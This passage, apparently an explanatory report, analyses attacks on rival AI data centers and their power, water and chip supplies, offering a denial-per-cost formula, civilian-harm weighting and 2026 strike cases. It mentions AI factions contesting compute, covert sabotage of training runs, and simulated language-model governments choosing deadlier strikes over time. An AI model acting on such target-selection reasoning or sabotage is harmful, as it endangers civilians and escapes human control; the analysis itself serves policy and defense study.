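# Attacking a rival's AI compute: data centers compared with the power, water and chip supplies behind them

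## What does a data center depend on, and why would anyone try to cut it off?

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. The processing capacity of those chips is called compute. The chips sit in data halls, which need a steady supply of electricity, some way to get rid of heat (often with water) and, every few years, new chips. Someone who wanted to stop a rival's AI systems could attack the halls or an upstream target, meaning anything a hall needs from outside.

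The choice of target matters to people who have nothing to do with AI, because many of these supplies are shared infrastructure, which also serves homes and hospitals. Dedicated infrastructure, such as a gas plant that a company builds for one campus, serves only the data center.

### The supply chain

| Link | What it does | Who else usually depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Feeds the power plant, by pipeline, rail or road | Household heating, industry, other power plants |
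| Power plant | Generates the electricity | Everyone on the same grid, unless the plant belongs to the campus |
| Transmission line | Carries high-voltage power over long distances | Towns and factories in the region |
| Substation | Steps the voltage down to a level the site can use | Varies: a large campus often has its own, a smaller site may share one with a district |
| Cooling water | Carries heat out of the building | Customers of the same public water system |
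| New chips | Expand and replace the installed hardware | Makers of phones, cars and game consoles, who buy from some of the same factories |

One AI chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that servers, networking and cooling bring the draw of a whole data center to roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

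The largest data centers use as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the largest site at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026, which covers the computing hardware but not the cooling. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI estimates a facility's total peak demand by multiplying its IT power by a factor that defaults to about 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators. With the 1.2 factor, the largest site would need about 1,240 megawatts. The largest planned site should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028. All of these figures are estimates, many of them based on satellite images and permits, and about one in five is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

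Data centers of every kind still use only around 1.5% of global electricity, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), but they are concentrated in certain regions. In Virginia, they used nearly 26% of the state's electricity in 2023, according to an industry research institute cited by Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*. In a region like that, data centers and the public depend on the same power plants and lines to a greater extent than the global average suggests.

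Many developers say they will power their campuses without the grid, but few have done so yet. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) describes the largest proposals as multi-gigawatt campuses with their own off-grid energy supply, while others would combine the grid with smaller plants on site. In July 2026 Axios' *Future of Energy* (2026) reported that the research firm Cleanview had counted 59 data centers, with about 90 gigawatts between them, that planned on-site power. Only four were operating and six were under construction. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency expects perhaps 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power for data centers by 2030 and finds that most operators still prefer a grid connection. One reason is cost. A plant that has to be reliable without the grid needs 30% to 70% more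 capacity than the load it serves, so a campus that needs 1,240 megawatts would have to install about 1,600 to 2,100 megawatts.

A data center with its own gas-fired power plant still needs a supply of gas. Even if the campus has its own pipeline, the gas will usually come from fields and trunk lines that also supply other customers. With dedicated infrastructure, the data center's supply splits from the public's further upstream.

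### Water

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two stages of data center cooling. First, air or a closed loop of liquid carries heat from the servers to a heat exchanger without consuming water. The facility then has to release the heat outdoors. Many sites evaporate water in cooling towers to do this, because evaporation takes less electricity than blowing air over dry coils.

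Cooley and Shimabuku, who work on water policy at the Pacific Institute, collected figures for 65 large data centers around the world. The median site withdrew 121,000 gallons (about 460,000 liters) a day, and the largest user withdrew 3.9 million gallons. Drinking water, mostly from municipal systems, made up 76% of the total. These daily averages over a year understate the problem for the town because cooling demand is concentrated in hot weather. Han and colleagues find that use on the hottest day is often six times the daily average and sometimes more than ten times. At six times the average, the median site would need over 700,000 gallons on its hottest day, when residents are also likely to be using the most water. Some planned sites may request as much as 8 million gallons a day.

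Few data centers have private wells or river intakes, so they share a water supply with other users more consistently than they share a power supply. They can also do without water more easily than electricity. A site with dry cooling equipment can stop using evaporative cooling, but it will need more electricity. At one company's new campuses in Louisiana, evaporative cooling cuts power demand by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling. Much of a data center's water use also takes place elsewhere, mainly at power plants and chip factories. In the studies that Cooley and Shimabuku reviewed, estimates of this indirect consumption range from 2.4 to 12 times what the site itself consumes.

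### Chips: the stock and the flow

A data center needs a continuing supply of power and water, but its chips keep working long after they are delivered. An attacker could therefore target either the chips already installed or the supply of new ones.

AI data centers depend on very few companies for their chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The memory makers also supply phones, cars and game consoles, and Epoch AI reports that demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all of those industries in 2025. Disrupting the chip supply would therefore harm civilians too, though in a different way from cutting power. A hospital that loses power has only hours to cope, while a shortage of memory chips would mean delays and higher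 costs for manufacturers such as carmakers.

By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips. The computing capacity they add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown about 2.5 times a year. If the total stock has grown at the same rate, it was 40% of its current size a year ago, so 60% of today's compute was added in the last twelve months and 84% in the last twenty-four. The real share may be a little higher, since Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the global stock tripled during 2025.

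Cutting off a rival's supply of new chips takes away none of the compute it has today, but a year later, a competitor who kept receiving chips would have two and a half times as much compute as the rival. Destroying some of the rival's existing chips does immediate damage, but the rival can replace them fairly soon if it can still get new ones.

New chips are also useless without the other inputs a data center needs. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models two states competing over AI. Each state's growth depends on chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, and a state with plenty of chips still stalls if it lacks the electricity or water to run them. Its rival can try to degrade any of these inputs through physical attack, cyber operations, economic pressure or other means. The model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it shows which inputs a rival could target but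 not which would be easiest to degrade.

### Denial and destruction

Denial means keeping a rival from using compute for a time, whether or not the chips survive. For example, a data center without power cannot run its chips, even if they are undamaged.

How much denial an attack achieves depends on two durations. Buffer time (B) is how long the site keeps running on batteries, stored fuel or tanks of water after an outside supply stops. Restoration time (R) is how long it takes, from the same moment, to repair, replace or work around what was lost. The site is down for R − B, and if B is longer than R, it never goes down. Destroying the chips is also a form of denial, in which B is zero and R is the time it takes to get new chips and a place to run them, which is usually long.

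Idle chips also lose value, because newer ones outperform them. Epoch AI found that leading chip designs are used to train the largest models for a median of 3.9 years after release. A six-month shutdown would take up about an eighth of that time.

The formula applies to one site, and a rival may have many. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. This is a high concentration for a worldwide industry, but an owner with several sites can move work between them. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, also expects companies to link distant data centers by fiber-optic cable to train a single model. One data center may serve many customers, so shutting it down can affect users who have no part in the conflict, even when the attacker leaves the public grid alone.

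### Why a rival would want denial

The best-known account of the motive is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. It considers a state that sees a rival getting close to AI far more capable than its own. The rival could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate everyone else for good. Either way, the threatened state has a reason to disable the project before it is finished. Since each side can expect this of the other, the three expect a standoff that they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

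What the threatened state wants here is delay, and denial can supply that. The proposal includes an example of an escalation ladder, from the mildest step to the most severe:

1. Espionage against developers' communications, devices and facilities.
2. Covert sabotage, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), secretly spoiling training runs or making chips fail more often.
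3. Overt sabotage: cyberattacks on data centers or "corresponding power plants", and deletion of code.
4. Kinetic attacks, meaning physical ones, on data centers or corresponding power plants.
5. Broader hostilities: large attacks on many data centers, or threats against assets unrelated to AI.

The ladder lists the power plant twice, both times on the same rung as the data center. It ranks actions mostly by the means of attack and treats the two targets within a rung as interchangeable. This seems reasonable for a plant that serves only the campus, but a plant that also serves a city is harder to place. An attack on it belongs on rung 4 because it is a "corresponding" power plant, yet it is also an asset unrelated to AI for the people in the city, which puts the attack on rung 5. Two governments could easily interpret the same strike differently, which is the kind of misreading the ladder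 is meant to prevent.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they advise building large data centers in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger cities. Developers are already moving to rural areas for their own reasons. Cooley and Shimabuku cite a count in which 87% of existing US data centers are in urban areas but more than two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas. Distance protects a city from a strike on the data hall, but much less from a strike on a power plant or transmission line that the city and the hall both depend on.

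The motive for cutting off a data center depends on two conditions, both of which could change. Barnett and Scher argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that a standoff of this kind stays stable only while states can see each other's projects and can sabotage them. Both conditions probably hold as long as frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips.

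All of this reasoning concerns states. An AI faction is one or more AI systems, with or without human allies, acting as one side in a conflict. No AI faction has ever fought another. The physical part of the reasoning applies best to AI factions, because an AI system needs powered chips whoever directs it, and a faction that lost its compute would lose its own ability to act as well as a tool. The part about deterrence applies less well, because it assumes governments with territory to lose and a known location. If a faction had copies of itself in many ordinary data centers, there might be no single site or power plant worth cutting off.

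### The claim

The argument that an attacker would go upstream has three premises:

1. Data halls are hard to hit.
2. The supplies they depend on are easier to hit.
3. Losing those supplies stops the compute.

If all three hold, an attacker who wants to deny a rival the most compute for the least effort will target fuel, power or water rather than the data hall. Bystanders depend on most of the same supplies, so attacks between AI factions would shift toward the things the public needs most, even if no one intended to harm the public.

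The first premise, that data centers are hard to hit, is doubtful, at least when the attacker is a state. Hendrycks and colleagues write that above-ground data centers cannot currently be defended from hypersonic missiles. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College call data centers attractive targets because they are large, fixed and costly. Iranian strikes had reached several in the Gulf that spring. Vogt and Kollars add that the local power, water and data links "can also be targeted", which supports the view that upstream attacks are possible but doesn't show whether they are easier. Data centers may still be hard to hit for an attacker without missiles or drones, such as an AI faction that can act only through computer networks.

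Assessing the second premise requires a common measure. A transmission line may be easy to damage but quick to repair, in which case the attacker has to attack it repeatedly. The third premise depends on R and B, and on whether the owner can move the work elsewhere.

The conclusion that an attack would also harm bystanders requires that they share the supply with the data center, which none of the three premises includes. An on-site gas plant at a remote campus could satisfy all three, but attacking it would not cut off power to the nearest town.

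## How can the cost of hitting different targets be compared?

To compare a transmission line with a data hall, an attacker needs an estimate of how much compute the rival would lose for each unit of cost. A simple version is:

**expected denial per unit of cost = p × s × max(0, R − B) / C**

- p is the chance that the attack succeeds.
- s is the share of the rival's compute that depends on the target.
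- R is restoration time and B is buffer time, both in days, so max(0, R − B) is the downtime.
- C is the attacker's cost, including the retaliation it expects.

Multiplying the share of a rival's compute that an attack takes offline by the number of days it stays offline gives the loss in days of the rival's full compute. If a site with a fifth of the rival's compute is down for ten days, the rival loses the equivalent of two full days.

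Military planners have long made similar comparisons. From 1942, a group of American economists in London called the Enemy Objectives Unit advised the US air force on what to bomb in Germany. W. W. Rostow, a member, recalls in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting* that they compared the specific damage to the enemy with the cost of inflicting it. In *Waging Economic Warfare From London*, he adds that they wanted the smallest set of targets that would produce a large, fast and lasting military effect. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) describes the US Army's criteria for ranking assets, which include rough equivalents of s, p and R: how essential an asset is, how exposed it is and how hard it would be to recover from the damage.

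### An example with invented numbers

The numbers below are invented and do not describe any real site. Every row includes the same data hall, either as the target or as a customer of the shared supply.

| Target | p | s | R | B | C | Expected denial (days) | Denial per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | 0.5 | 0.2 | 300 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 3.0 |
| Shared supply | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14 | 3 | 2 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
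| Data hall, hardened | 0.05 | 0.2 | 300 | 0 | 10 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Shared supply, longer buffer | 0.8 | 0.2 | 14 | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary data hall is more than three times as good a target as the shared supply. Attacking the hall is less likely to succeed and costs five times as much, but a successful attack shuts it down for 300 days, compared with 11 days for a cut in supply. If the supply took more than about 40 days to repair, it would be the better target.

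Hardening the hall also reverses the order if it lowers p for the hall below about 0.15. Hardening it that much against a state with missiles would be very expensive. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that burying data centers deep underground would raise the total cost of a project to several hundred billion dollars. Against an attacker without missiles or drones, p might already be below 0.15 at an ordinary data center.

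A longer buffer makes the supply a worse target. Just over ten days of reserves would be enough to make it worse than even the hardened hall, and with 14 days an attack on the supply would not take the site down at all.

These comparisons assume that the attacker values the 300th day of denial as much as the first. An attacker who only needs to hold the rival back for the next 30 days gains nothing from the other 270, so the figure for the ordinary hall drops from 3.0 to 0.3, while the figure for the supply stays at 0.88. With these numbers, any attacker who needs the delay to last less than 88 days would attack the supply instead, even if no target has been hardened. A state trying to stop an AI project that is close to completion might well be in this position.

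The Allies faced a similar choice in 1944. The Enemy Objectives Unit wanted to bomb German oil production, but General Eisenhower chose the railways. According to Rostow, Eisenhower rejected the oil plan because nobody could guarantee that it would weaken German forces in the west within a month of the invasion.

The attacker's budget matters too. Someone with only 5 units to spend cannot attack the hall, however good value it is, and may attack the supply instead.

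### Retaliation

Expected retaliation is probably the hardest part of C to estimate, and it may depend on p. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for a nuclear first strike. Let V be the value of success, I the outlay and D the damage from retaliation, which comes only if the strike fails to disable the enemy's weapons. Striking pays when

pV > I + (1 − p)D

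The more damage retaliation would do, the more an attacker must stand to gain for an attack to be worthwhile. A lower chance of success, p, also raises the expected cost of an attack. Suppose the hall's cost of 10 is made up of an outlay of 4 plus the expected cost of retaliation, which is 12 if the attack fails. At p = 0.5, the expected cost is 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 10. At p = 0.05, it rises to 4 + 0.95 × 12 = 15.4, and the hardened hall's figure falls from 0.3 to about 0.19.

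The nuclear condition doesn't carry over well to states, because a state that loses a data center still has its missiles. It can retaliate whether or not the attack succeeds, and a successful attack may give it more reason to. The condition fits an AI faction better, because the faction might be unable to respond once it had lost its compute.

### Civilian harm

The measure does not count the people who lose power or water. The shared supply scores 0.88 whether it serves a thousand homes or a million, unless the harm comes back to the attacker through C, as it has in past wars. According to a column in VoxEU's debate on the economics of the Second World War, bombing cities stiffened resistance in both Britain and Germany, and Germany's submarine attacks on Atlantic shipping brought the United States into the First World War.

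Otherwise, harm affects the choice only if the attacker gives it a weight. Let E be the expected denial from an attack, H the expected civilian harm and w the cost that the attacker assigns to each unit of harm. The measure becomes E / (C + wH). Setting the upstream target (u) equal to the hall (h) and solving for w gives the weight at which the attacker is indifferent:

w* = (E<sub>u</sub>C<sub>h</sub> − E<sub>h</sub>C<sub>u</sub>) / (E<sub>h</sub>H<sub>u</sub> − E<sub>u</sub>H<sub>h</sub>)

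If attacking the hardened hall would harm no civilians and attacking the supply would kill 100 people on average (also an invented number), then w* = (1.76 × 10 − 3 × 2) / (3 × 100), or about 0.039. An attacker with a higher weight would switch back to the hall. At this weight, the attacker treats about 52 civilian deaths as equal to the 2-unit cost of the supply attack itself.

If attacking an upstream supply is cheaper than attacking the data hall, giving weight to harm can reverse the choice only when the upstream attack does more harm per day of denied compute. This is likely when the supply also serves other users, but may not be true when it serves only the data center.

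Armed forces don't usually put a price on each death, but the laws of war limit the harm they may do to civilians. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and attackers must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimize it, as the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in its casebook. If several targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker has to choose the one that endangers civilians least. On its face, this rule compares targets by their military advantage, not by advantage per unit of cost, so an attacker could not justify hitting the shared supply just because it was cheaper.

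The US military has also used numerical thresholds for expected civilian deaths, as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold was reportedly 35 for urban strikes. Under such a rule, C jumps at the threshold but does not rise with each expected death below it.

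Even an attacker who counts civilian deaths may count too few. For a set of simulated wars, Drinkall assigned each type of strike an expected number of civilian deaths, based on three historical cases per type. The number was 10 for a strike on a power facility, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital. Figures like these mostly count people killed in the attack itself, not those who die because the power is out.

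The blackout that hit Spain and Portugal for about ten hours in April 2025 gives some idea of the second group. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days. The total is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of −35 to 330, but the increase among people aged 65 to 84 is clearer (94 deaths, interval 63 to 125). *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* also finds a toll far above the seven deaths Spain officially confirmed, and suggests delayed emergency care and disrupted treatment of chronic illness as possible reasons. Most attacks on a data center's supply would affect a smaller area than this blackout, but the outage in the example lasts 14 days.

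The weight given to expected deaths may also change during a conflict. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises in which language models from 2024 and 2025 played the governments. The average expected death toll of the strikes they chose on civilian and dual-use targets (those with both civilian and military functions) rose from 16.5 early in the crisis to 27.7 late in the crisis. These models are old and the death tolls are rough estimates, so this is weak evidence about how a current AI system would choose.

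### What if the rival reroutes?

So far s has been a fixed number, but the rival will try to work around whatever it loses. The right value of s is therefore the share of compute that the rival would still lose after adapting, which may be much less than the share that normally uses the target. The Enemy Objectives Unit learned this from attacks on ball bearings, which it had judged the most economical way to hit German war production as a whole. In 1943 American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt, which made about half of Germany's supply, but the effect on war production was close to zero. According to the economist Mançur Olson, cited in the VoxEU column, manufacturers switched to plain bearings wherever those would do, and Germany moved workers and capital into rebuilding the lost capacity elsewhere.

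Researchers in operations research study this problem with attacker-defender models, also called interdiction models. The Center for Infrastructure Defense at the US Naval Postgraduate School traces the modern field to a 1993 paper by Kevin Wood, one of the four people behind *Defending Critical Infrastructure*. In the basic model, the attacker chooses a set of targets x that it can afford to hit. The operator then chooses flows y to run what remains of the network at the lowest possible cost:

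max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> cost(x, y)

The cost includes a penalty for demand that the operator cannot meet. The attacker expects the operator to respond as well as it can, so a link is worth attacking only to the extent that the operator would have trouble making up for its loss.

The best single target isn't always part of the best pair of targets. Suppose a large data hall has two power lines, either of which could carry its full load, and a hall half its size has only one. An attacker who can cut only one line will choose the small hall's, because the large hall would keep running on its other line. An attacker who can cut two will cut both of the large hall's.

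For this reason, Brown and colleagues see "a serious flaw" in ranked lists of assets, and the table above is such a list. It is useful for comparing single attacks, but an attacker with the resources for several can't simply choose targets in order from the top.

The same problem affects defense. Brown and colleagues added a third stage, in which the defender first decides what to protect, and tried it on a hypothetical test grid with 69 power lines. The attacker could cut four lines and the defender could protect eight. Without protection, the worst attack cost about $915,000 an hour in unmet demand. An obvious plan, protecting the four lines in that attack and then choosing the other four as well as possible, reduced the cost to $538,000. The optimal plan protected only two of those four lines and reduced it to $421,000, so losses under the obvious plan were almost 28% higher.

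These models need care when applied to attacks on compute, because they assume the attacker knows the network perfectly. That is a sensible precaution for a defender, but it makes the models less useful for predicting what a real attacker would do. Each solution also applies to only one case, and *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience* (2025) points out that the model must be run again if demand or either side's budget changes.

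A more important difference is the attacker's goal. In the grid model, the attacker wants to cause as much disruption as possible to everyone. Someone attacking a rival's compute wants one customer to lose power, but the grid operator decides who loses it by following a curtailment order, which sets which users are cut off first in a shortage. If the data center has priority, the operator can reroute power to it from other users. The attack will then mostly hit households, harming the public more than it would have without rerouting, and deny the rival very little. Harrison and Voth found that Britain and Germany both protected the war effort under economic warfare by shifting the burden onto civilians.

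Brown and colleagues also mention a model closer to the AI case, in which the United States chooses among embargoes, sanctions and military strikes to delay another country's nuclear weapons program. They write that the model applies to any complex industrial project that a competitor can delay. This suggests another correction to the measure, because a day of lost compute delays an AI project by a day only if the project is waiting for compute. If the developers are still preparing data, they may lose no time.

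### What the measure leaves out

The measure covers one attack at a time. If the attacker cuts the supply again just as repairs finish, before the site has refilled its reserves, the supply is off for 28 days. A site with a 14-day buffer, which a single attack could not shut down, would then be down for two weeks. Repeated attacks are expensive, though. With a three-day buffer, it would take 22 successful attacks on the supply to match the 300 days of downtime from one successful attack on the hall. At a success rate of 0.8, that means about 27 attempts and a cost of 55 units, compared with an average of 20 for the hall. Defenders would probably also get better at stopping the attacks. Still, repeated attacks can overcome substitution. According to the VoxEU column, repeated bombing of Germany's synthetic oil plants in the summer of 1944 pushed supply below consumption for good.

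**Reversibility.** An attacker can stop interfering with a power supply and let the data center come back, but it can't restore chips it has destroyed. A state that wants to pause a rival's project during negotiations might prefer a reversible 11-day outage to a 300-day outage caused by destroying chips, since it could offer to end the reversible one as part of a deal. A state that expects the rival to resume the project at the first opportunity would prefer to destroy the chips. Some of the harm a power outage does to bystanders is permanent even if the attacker restores the supply.

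**Uncertainty.** Putting averages into the formula can give the wrong answer. If repairs to the supply with a 14-day buffer are equally likely to take 4 days or 24, the average is 14, which suggests no downtime. But half of the successful attacks would shut the site down for ten days, so the expected downtime is five days and the score is 0.4, higher than the hardened hall's 0.3. Multiplying the terms can also mislead when they depend on one another, as p and C do. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, warns that a similar product formula, used to set priorities for protecting US infrastructure, can lead to poor decisions about where to spend money.

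The attacker may also be wrong about what the rival depends on. In *The Question of What to Target* (2010), the military historian Phillip Meilinger notes that the two agencies best informed about the German war economy looked at the same data in 1944, and one favored bombing railways while the other favored bombing oil. After the war, one historian who studied German railway records concluded that coal, which moved by rail, was the key, while another who worked from intercepted German signals favored oil. One of the main American planners argued in his memoirs that electricity should have been the top priority.

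## What happened when data centers were attacked directly?

Before 2026 there was little evidence on whether data halls are hard to hit, because attackers had rarely tried. Russia aimed some of its first cruise missiles at Ukrainian government data centers in 2022, but such attacks became common only in 2026. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (CEOBS, 2026) cites what it calls a conservative NBC News estimate of 27 attacks by 17 October and notes that more have followed.

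A count like this can't show how often attacks succeed (p), because news reports mostly cover the drones that get through. The reports are more useful for estimating restoration time (R) and harm to bystanders.

### The Gulf

On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two data centers in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, the same morning, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defense think tank.

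Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network, so that a fault in one zone leaves the others running. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A region can keep running after losing one zone, but the UAE region had lost two at once. Customers lost access to storage, databases and rented servers. Three large banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service, reported disruptions.

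Early assessments were too optimistic. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a March commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the damage moderate and the disruption extensive. In April, new attacks damaged a second AWS zone in Bahrain and took the whole AWS region offline, according to ServerNews' *Иран всё-таки «добил» облако AWS в Бахрейне* (2026). Iran claimed another strike there in the summer.

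On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore resources and data that existed only in one of the UAE zones or only in the Bahrain region. Bahrain was an entire region, so news reports that describe the loss of two data centers understate it. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) adds that the Bahrain damage exceeded what Amazon had designed its multi-zone services to survive. Amazon had not finished recovery work in the other two UAE zones.

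By then 198 days had passed since the first strikes. Amazon is replacing the damaged infrastructure and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027, so that region would be down for at least eight months. The R of 300 days in the invented example is realistic for a badly damaged site.

The strikes put Amazon's buildings out of use for most of a year, but many of its customers lost computing only until they could move elsewhere. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes a statement from Amazon that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

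Data centers in Iran were also attacked. On 11 March a strike hit one in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the army and the Revolutionary Guard. CSIS reports that the strike disrupted military pay and shut down online banking, at least temporarily.

### Ukraine

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecom sites from mid-September. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) and Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describe three attacks on Kyiv within four days:

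- **23 September:** Damage to two internet providers, Pavutyna and UTELS, caused internet problems for around 100,000 households in and around the city.
- **25 September:** A drone hit a business center that housed a data center of the telecom company Datagroup. It killed four people and injured seven. Datagroup's services kept running from backup sites.
- **26 September:** A strike on another office building forced the company Cosmonova to shut down its data center, which interrupted broadcasts by several television channels.

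The drone hit the Datagroup building, but the strike denied users very little. After the company had adapted, almost no computing depended on the site. Ukrainian officials saw no sign of damage to military or state communications, although Russia's defense ministry had claimed that the site processed intelligence for the armed forces.

Ukraine had been preparing for years by storing critical data on servers in allied European countries. Since the September strikes, some companies have also begun moving data abroad from damaged servers.

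### Russia

Ukraine responded in October with drone strikes on three of the six main data centers of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) and *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (Meduza, 2026) give the company's own account of the damage. The site in Sasovo stopped entirely after a strike on 8 October. In Kaluga, drones knocked out several modules on 9 October, but the rest of the site survived. The site near Vladimir went completely offline on 11 October.

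Payments, taxis, food delivery, email and Yandex's voice assistant failed for many users. Services run by banks, retailers and news outlets that rented Yandex's servers also failed. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported on 22 October that most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years. By then Ukraine had also struck a data center of Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October.

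Yandex had prepared to lose only one of its six data centers. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* describes regular drills in which the company shut one down and moved its load to the other five. If the six were the same size and Yandex needed five for its normal load, it could lose one without a shortfall. Losing two would leave it 20% short, and losing half of a third as well would leave it 30% short. The actual disruption was worse, since even the first strike caused widespread outages. An unplanned loss is probably much harder to manage than a drill.

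Amazon's zones and Yandex's drills had the same limitation because both companies had planned for accidents, which usually strike one site at a time, whereas an attacker can hit several. Yandex's customers were in a worse position because Russian law requires companies to store data inside the country, so they had fewer places to move their data than Amazon's or Datagroup's customers.

### Blast, power, fire and water

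A drone can stop a data hall without destroying the computers inside. In March Amazon reported that drone strikes had caused structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, led to water damage from fire suppression. It didn't say how much each contributed to the loss.

The first Bahrain zone went down because of what Amazon called a localized power issue. A hall that has only lost power can restart with its servers intact once the electrical equipment works again. The UAE zone that Amazon gave up on must have suffered something worse, because a power failure doesn't normally erase stored data. Blast, fire or water probably ruined the storage equipment or made it impossible to recover.

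Less is known about the damage to Yandex's data centers. *The Next Battlefield May Be the Data Centre Down the Road*, an opinion column (Nhamo, 2026), reports that a drone set the Sasovo site on fire. Yandex says that operations have "completely halted" at a site, but this describes its services, not how many servers burned.

An AI developer whose chips survive an attack could recover many months sooner, because it can move them to another building with enough power and cooling.

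Most data centers depend on cooling units and backup generators that stand in the open. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, notes that an attacker can disable a site by damaging this equipment without hitting the servers. The equipment is more exposed than the chips and probably quicker to replace. Unlike upstream power and water supplies, it serves only the data center, so it may give an attacker an easier target than the data hall without cutting off the public's power and water.

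### Which sites held AI chips?

Most of the sites ran ordinary cloud services.

| Site | What it ran | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Cloud storage, databases and rented servers | Unclear |
| Bank Sepah, Tehran | Banking and military payroll | None reported |
| Datagroup, Cosmonova and others, Ukraine | Telecom and hosting services | None reported |
| Yandex, three sites | Cloud and consumer services, plus three supercomputers | Yes |
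| Sberbank, Balakovo | Data center and AI hub | Unclear |
| VKontakte, St. Petersburg | Social media | None reported |

The clearest case is Yandex, which trains its AI models on three supercomputers, two of which were in Sasovo. They use Nvidia A100 chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. As of 12 October, it was uncertain whether the two in Sasovo had survived. The Sberbank site is harder to classify. The Associated Press calls it the bank's data center and AI hub, but the Council says it was still under construction. If so, the strike delayed future compute and took away little that was already running.

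Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Russian activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes set Russia "far behind in the AI race". The Council on Foreign Relations expects them to have minimal effect on the global race, because Russia was already years behind, but agrees that they will slow Russia's own efforts. The A100 came out in 2020, so an American company that lost some could replace them with much better chips, while Russia can't easily replace them. How long an owner takes to recover from the same fire therefore depends heavily on whether it can still buy chips.

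Evidence about cloud data centers applies well to AI data centers in one respect, because the buildings have much in common, but less well in others.

**Rerouting.** Amazon's customers could move because other regions had room. Work that needs AI chips can move only if AI chips are free elsewhere. Justin Copie, the chief executive of an Amazon partner, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity is. If most AI chips are busy, the owner has to choose which work to stop, and s (the share of the rival's compute that stays lost) will be higher for AI than it was for ordinary cloud services.

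An attack on a data center can permanently destroy a cloud company's customer data. An AI developer would mainly lose hardware, because it can keep copies of a model's weights at several sites at little cost compared with the chips.

The average data center covers around 100,000 square feet. Developers first planned a campus nearly 2,800 times that size, or ten square miles, for Stargate in Abu Dhabi, which Iran has threatened. Data halls would take up only part of such a campus, but there would still be many of them, and a drone that hits one leaves the others standing. Kaluga seems to have kept some of its capacity for the same reason. Shutting down a very large AI campus hall by hall could take dozens of successful attacks, so anything that serves the whole campus becomes a better target as the campus grows. This is probably the main reason to doubt that the next attackers will gain as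 much from hitting halls as the attackers of 2026 did.

### Why did the attackers choose data centers?

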